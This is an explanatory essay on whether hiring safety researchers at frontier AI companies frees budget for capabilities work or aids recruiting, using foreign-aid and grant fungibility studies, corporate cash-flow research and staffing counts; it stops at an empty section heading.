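# Budget fungibility and recruiting effects of safety hiring at AI companies

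## What indirect effects is a safety hire said to have?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their technical staff do capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant mainly to make AI models more capable. Others do safety work, which is research and engineering meant mainly to reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm.

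Jan Leike's job at Anthropic is an example of safety work. Leike was one of the leading safety researchers at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that his new team would work on problems including scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check directly). An example of capabilities work is a job that OpenAI advertised in 2023 for a software engineer "to build and deploy powerful AI systems and products". Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, quotes the advert and complains that it appeared on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours later took the job down because it looked more like capabilities work than the original posting had. The boundary is often unclear, and a careers article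 by the same organisation calls the distinction "extremely fuzzy". The definitions above go by main purpose, so a safety job can still have side effects on capabilities.

The direct effect of a safety hire is the research that the person does. Critics of the companies say that there are also harmful indirect effects. They claim that a safety hire frees company funds for capabilities work, and that visible safety work improves a company's reputation, which helps it attract capabilities researchers and investors. People have argued over both claims mostly in posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk. The statements there tend to be short and often only partly explain the mechanism.

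### The claim about money

The budget claim starts from the premise that companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety. A model that does damage can bring lawsuits and regulation, and it hurts the company's brand. So a company will fund some safety work even if nobody in charge fears a catastrophe, and it will keep increasing that funding until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to it than another dollar spent on capabilities.

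Suppose, using invented figures, that such a company wants a particular safety job done and would have to pay $900,000 a year for a competent person with no special interest in the risk. A researcher who does care about the risk accepts $700,000 and does the job equally well. The company gets the safety work it wanted anyway and has $200,000 left to spend on capabilities. If a charity pays outside researchers to do the same work and publish it, the company saves the whole $900,000, and so may every other company that uses the results.

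The argument applies only to work that the company would otherwise have paid for, so the amount of money freed depends on how large a share of the work that is. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that highly theoretical safety research adds to the total because plausibly nobody would do it otherwise. It gives empirical safety research a smaller counterfactual impact, meaning that less of it depends on any particular person choosing to do it. On that reasoning, hiring a theorist frees little money, because the company had no plan to pay for theory.

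A company cannot save more on safety than it would have spent on it. Someone can therefore accept the budget claim in full and still think the sums trivial next to what the company spends on capabilities. Not everyone regards the saving as a harm, either. A person who trusts one company to use its money more responsibly than its rivals would count an extra $200,000 for that company as a small benefit.

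### The claim about reputation

Remmelt makes the recruiting claim most bluntly. He argues that working as a technical safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic is harmful in expectation, and the last of his four reasons is "safety-washing". He writes that a company which appears to take safety seriously finds it easier to hire "idealistic capability researchers", and that the same appearance helps it win over politicians and customers. He had made the same point about nine months earlier in an email to 80,000 Hours, asking how its staff weighed the good a safety employee might do against the company's use of that person's work to "attract other talented idealistic engineers and researchers".

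The post offers little support for the recruiting claim. It gives two mock slogans, one about using AI to "superalign" AI and one about pretty pictures of the inside of a model, but names no capabilities researcher who joined a company because of its safety work. The claim may still be true, but the post doesn't show how large the effect is.

Remmelt's list does not include investors, and the one investor pitch he mentions was about capability rather than safety. He says Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. Other critics add investors to the list, usually citing Anthropic as well. Its founders left OpenAI after a dispute, said that they would put safety first, and received money from wealthy people who shared their concerns.

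Safetywashing usually means using safety work for public relations when the work does little to reduce risk. The recruiting claim doesn't depend on safetywashing. A company with excellent safety research may attract more idealistic engineers than one whose research is for show, and if those engineers then do capabilities work, the effect that worries Remmelt occurs without any deception. Because he classes recruitment as "safety-washing", readers may wrongly suppose that defending the research answers the recruiting claim.

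Some researchers who work on extinction risk doubt that their work is very useful as publicity. They point out that most of the public finds the subject strange, and that a company can gain goodwill more cheaply through projects on bias or on sharing the benefits of AI. The reply is that the relevant audience is skilled machine-learning engineers, whom frontier AI companies want to hire and a good number of whom take extinction risk seriously. If so, the recruiting effect could be strong within a narrow group and close to zero outside it.

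Others accept that a safety team brings the company good press, but think the exchange is worthwhile because the team gets salaries and a few per cent of the computing power in return. Their opponents answer that a company which never has to delay a product under this arrangement gives up very little for its protection from criticism. Both sides agree that the company's reputation benefits, but they disagree about whether the safety team does enough with its resources to make up for that.

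### One hire, a team and a reputation

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. Derek Shiller, a commenter on the post, asked Remmelt whether it would be better if nobody at the three companies worked on safety, or if the companies kept filling those jobs but with less capable or less worried people. Remmelt replied that it depended on the work. He would welcome staff who narrowed the uses for which a company designs its systems, but would prefer that the companies not hire for roles that are close to ceremonial. Remmelt was describing what kind of safety team should exist, while a person with a job offer needs to know what would change if they accepted.

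An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A company has a safety team of 50, founders who talk about risk in public, and a published policy on when it will hold back a model. Each year ten capabilities researchers join who would not have come if the company had no reputation for safety. If the company closed the safety team, six of the ten would stay away, and the other four would still come because of the founders and the policy. If the company added a fifty-first member to the team, applicants would not notice and the same ten would join.

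The reputation brings in ten researchers a year, and the team of fifty brings in six, an average of 0.12 capabilities researchers a year per member. A fifty-first member would bring in none. One person's effect can also be higher than the average. A famous researcher may draw more attention than a dozen junior colleagues, and the first few members of a team may matter far more than the last few.

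*It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, a self-declared joke article on LessWrong with a serious point, models this difference. In the model, a company gains credibility worth *U* once it employs at least *k* safety-minded people. Each of them wants real safety concessions from the company in return for joining. If they bargained as a group, they could demand concessions worth up to *U*. But each one considers only whether joining is slightly better than staying away, and so accepts a tiny concession, ε. The company therefore gains *U* in exchange for concessions worth *k* × ε in total, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

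One commenter objected that the model leaves out bidding between AI companies for the same researchers, which should push the concessions up. A large supply of willing researchers pushes them back down. The threshold also makes it hard to use the model to blame individuals, because the *k*th hire adds all the credibility and every other hire adds none. Since nobody knows where the threshold lies, the sensible estimate for one hire is *U* multiplied by the chance of being the *k*th. For a company with a large and well-known safety team, that chance is probably very small.

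A company's reputation can also change without any change in the size of its safety team. When Leike left OpenAI, he said publicly that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Safety researchers can later resign and explain why, so hiring them could eventually help or hurt a company's reputation.

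### The fallback hire

If a candidate turns down a safety job, the company usually hires someone else, the fallback hire, so the effect of accepting the job is the difference between the two people. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* raised this as an objection to Remmelt, arguing that if you refuse, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take the job, and "the safety-washing will still be done, just marginally less effectively".

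Accounting for the fallback hire reduces both the benefit and the harm attributable to the candidate's acceptance. If the candidate would produce ten units of useful safety research a year and the fallback hire seven, acceptance adds three. If applicants and journalists cannot tell the two apart, acceptance adds nothing to the company's reputation, and if the two draw the same salary, it frees no money. A critic who blames the candidate for a share of the whole team's publicity ignores the fallback hire, as does a defender who credits the candidate with all ten units of research.

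When the company has no acceptable fallback hire, the full ten units count, and so does whatever the candidate adds to the company's reputation. The effect on the budget may then reverse. The candidate's salary and computing power are new costs, and the money for them comes out of capabilities work unless the company would have spent it on safety in some other way. In the earlier example, the hire freed $200,000 only because the fallback hire was equally skilled but more expensive. The budget claim depends on that comparison, which its proponents do not always spell out.

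The quality of the fallback hire is uncertain. Far more people want to join the safety teams of frontier AI companies than the teams have room for, which suggests that the next candidate would not be much worse at the research. That person may still care less about the risk, and several defenders of safety jobs rely mainly on this possibility. Shiller thinks capabilities researchers would take safety concerns more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. He adds that only employees can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour or leave a written trail of internal objections. These are also indirect effects of a safety hire, but they work in the opposite direction from the ones critics describe. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux for him. He had some hope that the presence of safety staff would be good on balance if they actually did it, but otherwise he could not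 see when their conversations with colleagues would ever slow anything down.

Remmelt also argues that the focus should be on what a whole community recommends, rather than on the fallback hire. One person taking the job may look harmless, he says, but if a whole community stopped recommending such jobs, it would signal publicly that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the companies. This may be a good argument for 80,000 Hours to consider, since its recommendations reach thousands of readers and may lend the companies some of its good reputation. It applies much less to a single candidate, because a private refusal sends no public signal.

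### Research that improves the product

Safety work can also speed up capabilities in a third way, often mentioned together with the other two, because some safety techniques make better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also turned out to be a large part of what made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

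*When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety research could lead to harm. The research makes AI systems better at doing what humans want, which also makes them more capable, and companies are more likely to release more capable systems. If safety is really hard, a system that its developers believe to be safe at release is probably unsafe, so the research has helped put a dangerous product into use. The effect of the research also depends on whether safety failures come in degrees. If they do, each piece of research makes the outcome somewhat less bad, and more of it is better. But if a system is either safe or disastrous, research that gets halfway may do nothing except encourage the release.

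80,000 Hours takes a milder view in its careers article. It says that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous, and gives the alignment of existing language models as an example. Remmelt asked what that claim was based on. The disagreement is about particular techniques, and studying how companies hire cannot settle it.

This third effect comes from the content of the research and would exist without any hiring. If a university group published the same method, every company would get the same improvement, and a safety researcher whose results have no commercial use produces no such improvement, whatever the salary does to the budget. Employment inside a company matters slightly, because colleagues can pick up a result sooner and, as Remmelt warns, someone who hears about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it. But the improvement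 to the product should be subtracted from the value of the research, and counting it as an effect of the hire as well would count it twice.

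## When does a safety hire free money for capabilities work?

The obvious objection to the budget claim is that employees cost money. If a company spends $1.0 million a year on a new safety researcher, including salary, shares, computing power and overheads, it has $1.0 million less for everything else, and some of that would have gone to capabilities work. This differs from a donation for safety work, which adds to the company's funds.

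The objection refutes the crudest version of the claim, that every safety hire is a gift to the company. The claim still holds when the company would otherwise have paid more for the same work. Economists call money fungible to the degree that a grant for one purpose lets the recipient move its own money to another. Hiring a salaried researcher can have the same effect, but only under rather narrow conditions.

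### The budget formula

Let *w* be the full yearly cost of the hire, and let *a* be what the company would pay to get the same safety output another way, such as through a fallback hire, a contractor, or engineers moved off other projects. The offset share, φ, is the share of that output the company would have bought anyway. The company spends *w* with the hire and would spend φ*a* on this work without it, assuming cost is proportional to output. The hire therefore frees φ*a* − *w*, which is negative when the hire costs more than it saves.

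Capabilities work gets only part of any spare money, since a company may also spend it on sales, keep it in the bank or borrow less. Call that part *k*, which has nothing to do with the threshold *k* in the joke article's model. The change in yearly spending on capabilities is then

Δ*C* = *k*(φ*a* − *w*)

The table shows this calculation with illustrative values of $1.3 million for *a* and 0.6 for *k*. In the middle column, the company pays the researcher's full cost of $1.0 million. In the right-hand column, an outside donor pays all of it, so *w* is zero.

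| Offset share (φ) | Change in capabilities spending if the company pays | Change if a donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$600,000 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$210,000 | +$390,000 |
| 0.77 | $0 | +$600,000 |
| 1 | +$180,000 | +$780,000 |

If the company would have bought all of the researcher's output anyway, the hire saves it $300,000, of which $180,000 goes to capabilities work. If it would have bought none, the hire is a new expense, and capabilities work loses $600,000. Capabilities funding stays the same when φ, the share of the output the company would have bought anyway, equals *w*/*a*, which here is 0.77.

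A salaried hire thus frees money only if the researcher is a bargain, meaning that *a* is greater than *w*, and the company would otherwise have bought nearly all of the output elsewhere. The earlier example of a researcher who accepts $700,000 for a $900,000 job met both conditions, because it assumed that the company wanted the whole job done regardless. If the company had wanted only half of it done, the alternative would have cost $450,000, and the hire would have left the company $250,000 worse off.

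The more a safety researcher's computing power costs, the less likely the hire is to free any money. Suppose that the $700,000 researcher also uses $1.0 million of computing power a year, and that a replacement would use just as much. The researcher then costs $1.7 million in total, and the replacement would cost $1.9 million. The saving is still $200,000, but the break-even offset share rises from 0.78 to 0.89, because the discount applies only to pay, which is now a smaller part of the total cost.

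The offset share can also be negative. A new research lead may persuade the company to hire a team, or may find a problem that takes other people's time to fix. If a hire caused extra safety spending equal to half the value of the hire's own output, φ would be −0.5, and capabilities spending would fall by $990,000 using the table's figures. Critics of safety hiring seldom consider this possibility, though many people give it as their reason for wanting to work inside a company.

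The formula counts dollars spent. How much capabilities work those dollars buy depends on whether the binding constraint (the resource whose shortage limits output) is money, chips, or skilled staff.

### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Much of the disagreement about φ comes from different pictures of how a company decides what to spend on safety.

One possibility is that management sets a fixed safety budget each year and the safety team spends it. A new hire then displaces another safety expense of the same size, perhaps another researcher or some computing time, and capabilities spending does not change. In this case, φ*a* equals *w* in the formula. The harm critics describe disappears, and so does most of the benefit defenders describe. With the figures from the table, the $1.0 million would otherwise have bought 77 per cent as much safety output as the hire produces, so the hire adds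 only the remaining 23 per cent.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses "safety budget" more broadly to mean how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety. This includes leaving a model untrained or unreleased as well as paying for precautions. The post treats the budget as limited but not fixed, because employees the company values can raise it, for example by threatening to leave, and can choose what the concession should be. A safety researcher who does this successfully has an offset share below the fixed-budget figure, since some of the spending is new.

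In the other case, a regulator or the public demands a fixed amount of safety, and the company meets the demand as cheaply as it can. It would have done so without this hire, so φ is 1. The hire adds nothing to safety, and if the researcher is a bargain, capabilities spending rises by *k*(*a* − *w*), or $180,000 in the example. For a salaried hire, this is the worst outcome the formula allows when φ is between 0 and 1, and it is close to what proponents of the budget claim seem to have in mind.

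However, a target covers only what the people who set it can see. Redwood Research points out that a developer under pressure from regulators, governments, poorly informed staff or the public will try to satisfy those people, which may have little to do with reducing the risk. Suppose a regulator requires a written risk assessment before each release. A researcher hired to write the assessments replaces someone else the company would have paid to write them. The hire frees that money, so φ is 1. A colleague on the same team who studies a danger the regulator has never heard of doesn't help the company meet the requirement. The company would not have paid anyone else to do that work, so φ is near 0.

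### When a donor pays the researcher

The budget claim is strongest when someone other than the company pays for the safety work. A charity might fund a fellow who works inside the company, or an outside group that publishes methods the company can use. The company's cost, *w*, is then zero, and the formula becomes Δ*C* = *k*φ*a*. There is no break-even point, because the company saves the full price of any work it would otherwise have bought. At an offset share of 0.5, a salaried hire in the example cuts capabilities spending by $210,000, while a donor-paid researcher raises it by $390,000.

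The table's two columns differ by $600,000 in every row, which is the researcher's cost multiplied by *k* and does not depend on φ. A donor who takes over the cost of someone already on the payroll gives the company $1.0 million, whatever that person works on.

The company usually still has some costs, since it has to supervise a visiting fellow and supply computing power. If these cost $300,000 a year, the break-even offset share in the example is 0.23. Published work can save money at several companies at once, and each company has its own φ.

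### What governments do with earmarked money

Nobody has measured φ for a safety hire. The nearest evidence is about organisations, mostly governments, that receive money for a stated purpose. Aid donors have long worried, much as people now worry about AI companies, that a loan for schools may let a finance ministry spend its own school money on soldiers.

Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, estimated offset shares for 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. They defined φ as the share of an earmarked sum that a government can treat as general revenue. To measure it, they compared how much a sector's budget grew with each dollar of cheap foreign loans to the sector and with each dollar the government had from any other source. In transport and communication, a dollar of loans went with $0.92 of extra spending in the sector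 (*b*), and a dollar of other money with $0.10 (β). This gives φ = (1 − *b*)/(1 − β) = 0.09, meaning that governments could treat only about 9% of the loans as general revenue.

The estimates for other sectors were very different. They were 0.65 for energy and 1.08 for agriculture, where governments appear to have withdrawn about as much of their own money as the lenders put in. The authors also count education among the sectors where governments diverted the loans, but that conclusion is weak because their four estimates for education range from −2.99 to 1.57, depending on the method and the spending data. One of the estimates for health is 45. Only the estimates for transport, energy and agriculture are consistent enough to use, and even the energy estimate rises from 0.65 to 0.92 when the authors estimate all the sectors together.

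They tentatively suggest two reasons why the money for transport stayed in that sector. Lenders to the sector often require the government to pay a large part of the cost itself. Transport projects are also hard to scale down, so a government can't respond to a loan for a bridge by building slightly less of it. They found no sign that aid ended up in defence budgets. A government may well move its own money out of agriculture without moving it to the use that donors fear, which is the same distinction as between φ and *k*.

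The estimate also depended on which countries were included. In the 14-country sample, a dollar of aid raised total government spending by $0.95. In a larger sample of 38 countries, it raised spending by $0.33, and Feyzioglu and colleagues infer that governments used the rest to keep taxes lower. The larger sample lacked the data to show how aid affected spending in each sector.

### Aid that never enters the budget

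Many such estimates may be too high because government accounts leave out some aid. Van de Sijpe's blog post *Fungibility and off-budget aid* (CSAE, Oxford) gives an example. A donor builds a hospital and pays the builders directly. The government does not change its own spending, so the country gains a hospital and there is no offset. But because the money never passes through the government's books, recorded health spending does not rise. A researcher who expects a dollar of aid to add a dollar to recorded spending will see no increase and wrongly conclude that the government diverted all the aid.

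The right test for aid outside the budget is whether the government's own spending falls. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, applied it to education and health aid in 108 countries from 1990 to 2003. When he combined all aid, as is usual, an extra dollar of education aid was associated with almost no extra recorded spending, and an extra dollar of health aid with $0.26, so both seemed highly fungible. He then separated programme aid, which goes through the government's budget, from technical cooperation, in which donors themselves pay for experts, training and scholarships. A dollar of programme aid was associated with $1.21 of extra spending on education and $0.84 on health. Technical cooperation had practically no effect on governments' spending of their own money, so there was little offset of either kind of aid.

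The result for programme aid is fragile. Few countries received much of it, and leaving out Lesotho alone lowers the education figure from $1.21 to $0.82. When Van de Sijpe used year-to-year changes instead of levels, the effect turned negative, and in models that allow for slow adjustment it became too imprecise to interpret. The result for technical cooperation was much more robust. In his lowest long-run estimate for education, each dollar of technical cooperation reduced the government's own spending by $0.30.

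He also re-examined a 2010 *Lancet* paper by Lu and colleagues, which found that governments in the long run cut their own health spending by about a dollar for every dollar of health aid. He argued that this result depended on treating all the aid as if it were recorded in government budgets. *The fungibility of health aid* (2013), a reply, accepted the distinction between on-budget and off-budget aid but called his conclusions overstated. It maintained that the original data captured on-budget aid well enough, and it tested the question again with 23 more countries and four more years. Between them, the two sides have defended long-run offset shares for health aid from about 0 to about 1.

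A randomised experiment avoids most of these accounting problems. *An experiment on foreign aid and public spending changed our thinking* (Jablonski, Seim and Ahlback, 2020) describes a study in which 460 members of parliament and local councillors in Malawi made real decisions about which schools in their areas should get a set of education supplies. The researchers first told some of the politicians, chosen at random, which schools already had foreign aid projects. Those politicians were 22 to 29 per cent less likely to give anything to a school with a project.

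In interviews, the politicians mostly cited fairness and need to explain their choices. They said that donors had overlooked some schools, often because of bad roads, and that these schools should have a turn. Those who knew about the aid were no more likely than the others to favour their supporters or their relatives' schools. The experiment is the cleanest evidence that recipients offset aid when they know about it. But it cannot show money leaving education, because the politicians could only shift school supplies between schools.

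### The flypaper effect

Separate research on grants from national to local governments finds that towns spend much more of a grant than standard theory predicts. In the theory, a town that receives a $1 million grant should raise its spending by the same small amount as if its residents had become $1 million richer, and return the rest through lower taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reviews the evidence against this. An extra dollar of residents' income raises local public spending by $0.02 to $0.05, while an extra dollar of grants raises it by $0.30 to $1.00. The effect takes its name from the economist Arthur Okun's remark that money seems to stick where it hits.

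The flypaper effect shows that full fungibility is the wrong default, but assuming no fungibility is often wrong too, since studies typically find partial fungibility. If $0.40 of a grant dollar stays in public spending, $0.60 does not, and the offset share is roughly 0.6.

The most useful studies use grants that changed for reasons outside the recipient's control. Inman describes four, with widely differing results. Ladd found that American states spent $0.40 of each extra dollar of revenue that a 1986 tax reform happened to bring them. Singhal found that states put $0.20 of each dollar from a legal settlement with tobacco companies into tobacco control, while ordinary income had almost no effect on that spending. Dahlberg and colleagues compared Swedish municipalities just above and just below a cut-off for extra national aid, and found that municipalities spent the whole dollar. Gordon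 found that American school districts spent all of their extra federal money in the first year, but after three years the effect had gone, and most of the money had returned to residents as lower local taxes.

Gordon's result suggests that an organisation may need a few budget rounds to undo a grant. If so, φ for a donor-paid fellow might be low in the first year and much higher in the third. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The other three effects lasted, and *The impact of aid on total government expenditures*, a working paper on foreign aid, found that aid was highly fungible in the short run and only partly so in the long run.

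Whether to expect the effect in a company depends partly on why it exists. Inman considers several explanations. Researchers may have mistaken matching grants for plain ones, or left out something that affects both grants and spending. Voters may misunderstand how grants work, or keep public and private money in separate mental accounts. He thinks none of these is sufficient and that the most promising explanation is political: citizens cannot fully control what their officials do with money from elsewhere. One study he cites found that large school districts in New York kept the whole grant, while small ones treated it much like ordinary income. This is consistent with voters having more control over small districts.

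Evidence from foreign aid is similar. Marshall, Saunoris and Woodbury (2021) found in *The flypaper sticks even when aid travels overseas* that a dollar of foreign aid raised public spending by $0.21 to $0.42, compared with $0.09 to $0.16 for a dollar of domestic income. The effect was strongest in less democratic countries and absent in more democratic ones. Taken at face value, 58 to 79 cents of each aid dollar did not become extra public spending. If some of the aid bypassed the recipients' budgets, as Van de Sijpe's work suggests it often does, the true offset would be smaller.

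Most of this research examines whether money goes to public spending as a whole or stays with taxpayers, which differs in an important way from a safety hire. The closest equivalent in a company would be whether a windfall stays in the business or goes to shareholders, which bears on *k* more than on φ. Gordon's schools and Singhal's tobacco programmes are closer to the case of one department in a larger organisation. The offset share is 0.8 for tobacco control and ranges from 0 to nearly 1 for schools.

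### Money moving inside one company

Companies are a better comparison than governments, but the studies of companies examine whether one division's fortunes affect another's budget, rather than what happens to earmarked money.

Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) examined how the 1986 collapse in oil prices affected companies that produced oil but also owned unrelated businesses. These companies cut investment in their non-oil units by significantly more than the typical company in those industries did, and the cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. The price of oil should not have affected these units if each business's investment depended only on its own prospects. Lamont concluded that the divisions were drawing on a common pool of cash. In such a company, other teams could use any money saved on the safety team.

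In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997), Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve, examined the same 26 companies one by one and disagreed. Schnure reasons that if a company had more cash than it wanted to invest in 1985 but too little in 1986, its 1986 investment would equal its cash flow, so its investment must have fallen by less than its cash flow did. Only 12 of the 26 companies fit this description. Six cut investment even though their cash flow rose in 1986. DuPont, for instance, cut capital spending by $309 million while its cash flow rose by more than $750 million. Seven others cut investment by far more than the cash flow they had lost.

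The companies also behaved as if they had enough money. Their combined cash and securities rose by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion, and more than half of them bought back their own shares. Schnure thinks they invested less because they saw fewer good opportunities. Nervousness after a shock might explain the larger reserves, but a nervous company would be unlikely to buy back shares at the same time. Schnure's critique seriously weakens Lamont's interpretation.

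In the budget formula, Schnure's point is about *k*. If a company has more cash than it wants to invest, *k* is close to zero. The company will not do more capabilities work because a safety hire saved it $300,000, or less because a safety hire cost it $1.0 million. People who reassure themselves that their salary comes out of the capabilities budget are assuming a high *k*, as are critics who say that these people's discount goes into that budget.

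The answer is different for a company that is short of cash. Shin and Stulz found that investment by the smallest division of a diversified company depends significantly on the other divisions' cash flow, and more so in companies with heavy debts or poor prospects. They also found that each division's share of the money tended to persist, a pattern they call bureaucratic rigidity, and they could not confirm that companies direct money towards divisions in industries with better opportunities. If AI companies budget in this way, money that a safety team saves may well stay with the safety team. That would be close to the fixed-budget case, in which a hire does not change capabilities spending.

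Oil companies also provide some evidence of how firms use an unexpected gain. The Persian Gulf crisis of 1990 briefly raised oil prices, giving producers a one-time windfall without changing what was worth investing in. *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow* (Harford and Haushalter, 1998) reports that most of the firms used the windfall to expand, with considerable variation, and that firms whose managers owned more of the shares expanded less. A *k* well above zero is therefore plausible for many companies, although expansion includes much besides research.

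### What carries over to an AI company

Nearly all the estimates of φ come from gifts and loans on easy terms, so they apply most directly to a donor-paid researcher. For a salaried hire, one has to put them through the formula and subtract *w*. With the estimate of 0.65 for energy loans and the illustrative costs used above, a donor-paid researcher would raise capabilities spending by $507,000, and a salaried one would lower it by $93,000. The agriculture estimate of about 1 is high enough for a salaried hire to free money in this example, but the transport estimate and the 22 to 29 per cent in Malawi are far too low.

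Technical cooperation is the form of aid most like a donor-paid safety researcher, because the donor hires the expert and the recipient gets the expert's work. It is also the form for which Van de Sijpe found the least displacement, which should make critics less confident about the case where their argument is strongest in theory. Displacement may be low because governments often do not know what donors are doing in their country. That explanation does not apply to a researcher inside an AI company, since the company knows who works there. It may know less about outside groups, so research at a university or a charity could have a lower offset share than the same research by a fellow inside the company. Displacement may also be low because donors pay for things the government never meant to buy, and this could easily be true of safety research too.

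Lumpiness and matching probably apply to safety hiring too. A company that has decided to run a large safety experiment can't easily run only three-quarters of it when outside help arrives. Some senior researchers can also insist on computing power or junior staff as a condition of joining. Like the matching rules on transport loans, these conditions make it harder for the company to cut back elsewhere.

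A government usually has to pass a new budget before it can move money between departments, while a chief executive can do it in an afternoon. This should make offsetting easier in a company, although the sticky shares that Shin and Stulz describe suggest that executives may not use this freedom.

Rapid growth makes offsetting harder to detect. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that donors try to prevent offsetting by requiring a government to keep up its previous spending. They say this fails when the government's income swings from year to year, because last year's budget no longer shows what it would have spent without the aid. The revenue of frontier AI companies has been growing very fast. If a company doubles its safety spending after a donor funds a group of fellows, it may have offset most of the gift, because it might have tripled that spending without the gift.

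Selection also makes φ hard to estimate. Inman describes work by Knight on American highway grants, which tended to go to the states that valued highways most and would have built more of them anyway. In a simple comparison, every grant dollar therefore seemed to add a dollar to road spending, and the estimate fell once Knight corrected for this. Safety researchers likewise prefer companies that already take safety seriously. A company that attracts many of them and also spends heavily on safety may be doing so for its own reasons, so the correlation is weak evidence about φ.

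None of the studies deals with labour, but a company can move people as well as money. Suppose an engineer spends half her time testing models for dangerous behaviour because nobody else is available. When a new safety researcher takes over the testing, the engineer goes back to making models more capable. The formula accounts for this if *a* includes the cost of her time. But if good engineers are scarce, half her time may be worth more to the company than half her salary, and the formula then understates the effect. When a hire relieves capabilities staff of safety work, the freed time is probably a more serious concern than the freed money.

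For an ordinary vacancy, how the job came about is probably a better guide to the offset than any estimate from foreign aid. If the company created the post for a particular candidate, φ is near zero. If management had already approved the post and identified an equally good fallback candidate, φ is near 1, and the hire frees only the amount by which the fallback's cost would have exceeded *w*.

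## What do AI companies' spending and staffing show?

Knowing how much safety work a company does now helps in judging how much it would do without a given hire. Frontier AI companies do not publish this, and they declined to give staffing figures to a journalist who asked. Estimates come from outsiders who count people, job adverts or publications, and from the accounts that Anthropic published in late 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public.

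### Safety staff

Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had no data from the companies and relied on Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. According to the full text in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, it found a total of 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so the safety share was at most about 3.4%.

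The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report bugs for a reward. It also counted work on security and on protecting users' mental health, some of which has little to do with the risks most safety researchers worry about. But it must have missed people whose public profiles do not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number.

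Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the true number, because people in all its key teams work on safety. If so, outside counts could miss much of the offset, because they never included the product engineers who hand over their safety tasks to a new hire.

A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. For *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. Kokotajlo thought about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most valuable work as well as people can.

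Headcount is also a poor guide to how much a hire matters. Olson points out that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the long document of moral guidelines for its Claude models, and that a core team of about a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. She cites both as examples of how little the companies invest in work that brings them a lot of attention, but the examples also suggest that one good hire can greatly affect a company's reputation as well as its work.

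### Job adverts and publications

Job adverts give some idea of where a company wants to grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open roles at leading AI companies in early March 2026 in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Research accounted for 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs accounted for 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, which were 3% of its total. This implies about 700 openings overall and about 50 in research.

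Denain and Hutcheson do not give a separate figure for safety, and they warn that one advert may lead to ten hires or to none. Their data are more informative about *k*, the share of any spare money that goes to capabilities work. Both companies seem to spend much of their hiring budgets on selling existing models. If they spent money saved on a safety hire the same way, *k* would be well below 1, although successful salespeople would bring in revenue that could pay for capabilities work later.

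In January 2026 an analyst tried another measure, the share of a company's publications that are about safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The analyst gave each title to a Gemini language model, which estimated the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a separate curve for each company to see how the share changed over time.

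Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI. The companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped, so the data do not support a firm ranking.

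Commenters objected that the analyst had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that many of the company's safety posts appear only there. One commenter listed 15 missing posts, compared with a sample of 86, and said there were many others. If Anthropic has gradually moved its safety posts to that site, the decline may only reflect where it publishes. The analyst accepted the criticism and said the study needed a second version.

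The other objection, which is harder to address, is that companies seldom publish research that would help competitors build better models, so the count misses most of their capabilities work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how it staffs those models. The analyst had also suggested that Anthropic's capabilities teams might simply have become more vocal as its products became popular. The study is reasonable evidence of what the companies choose to publicise, but very weak evidence of what they spend.

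### What Anthropic's accounts show

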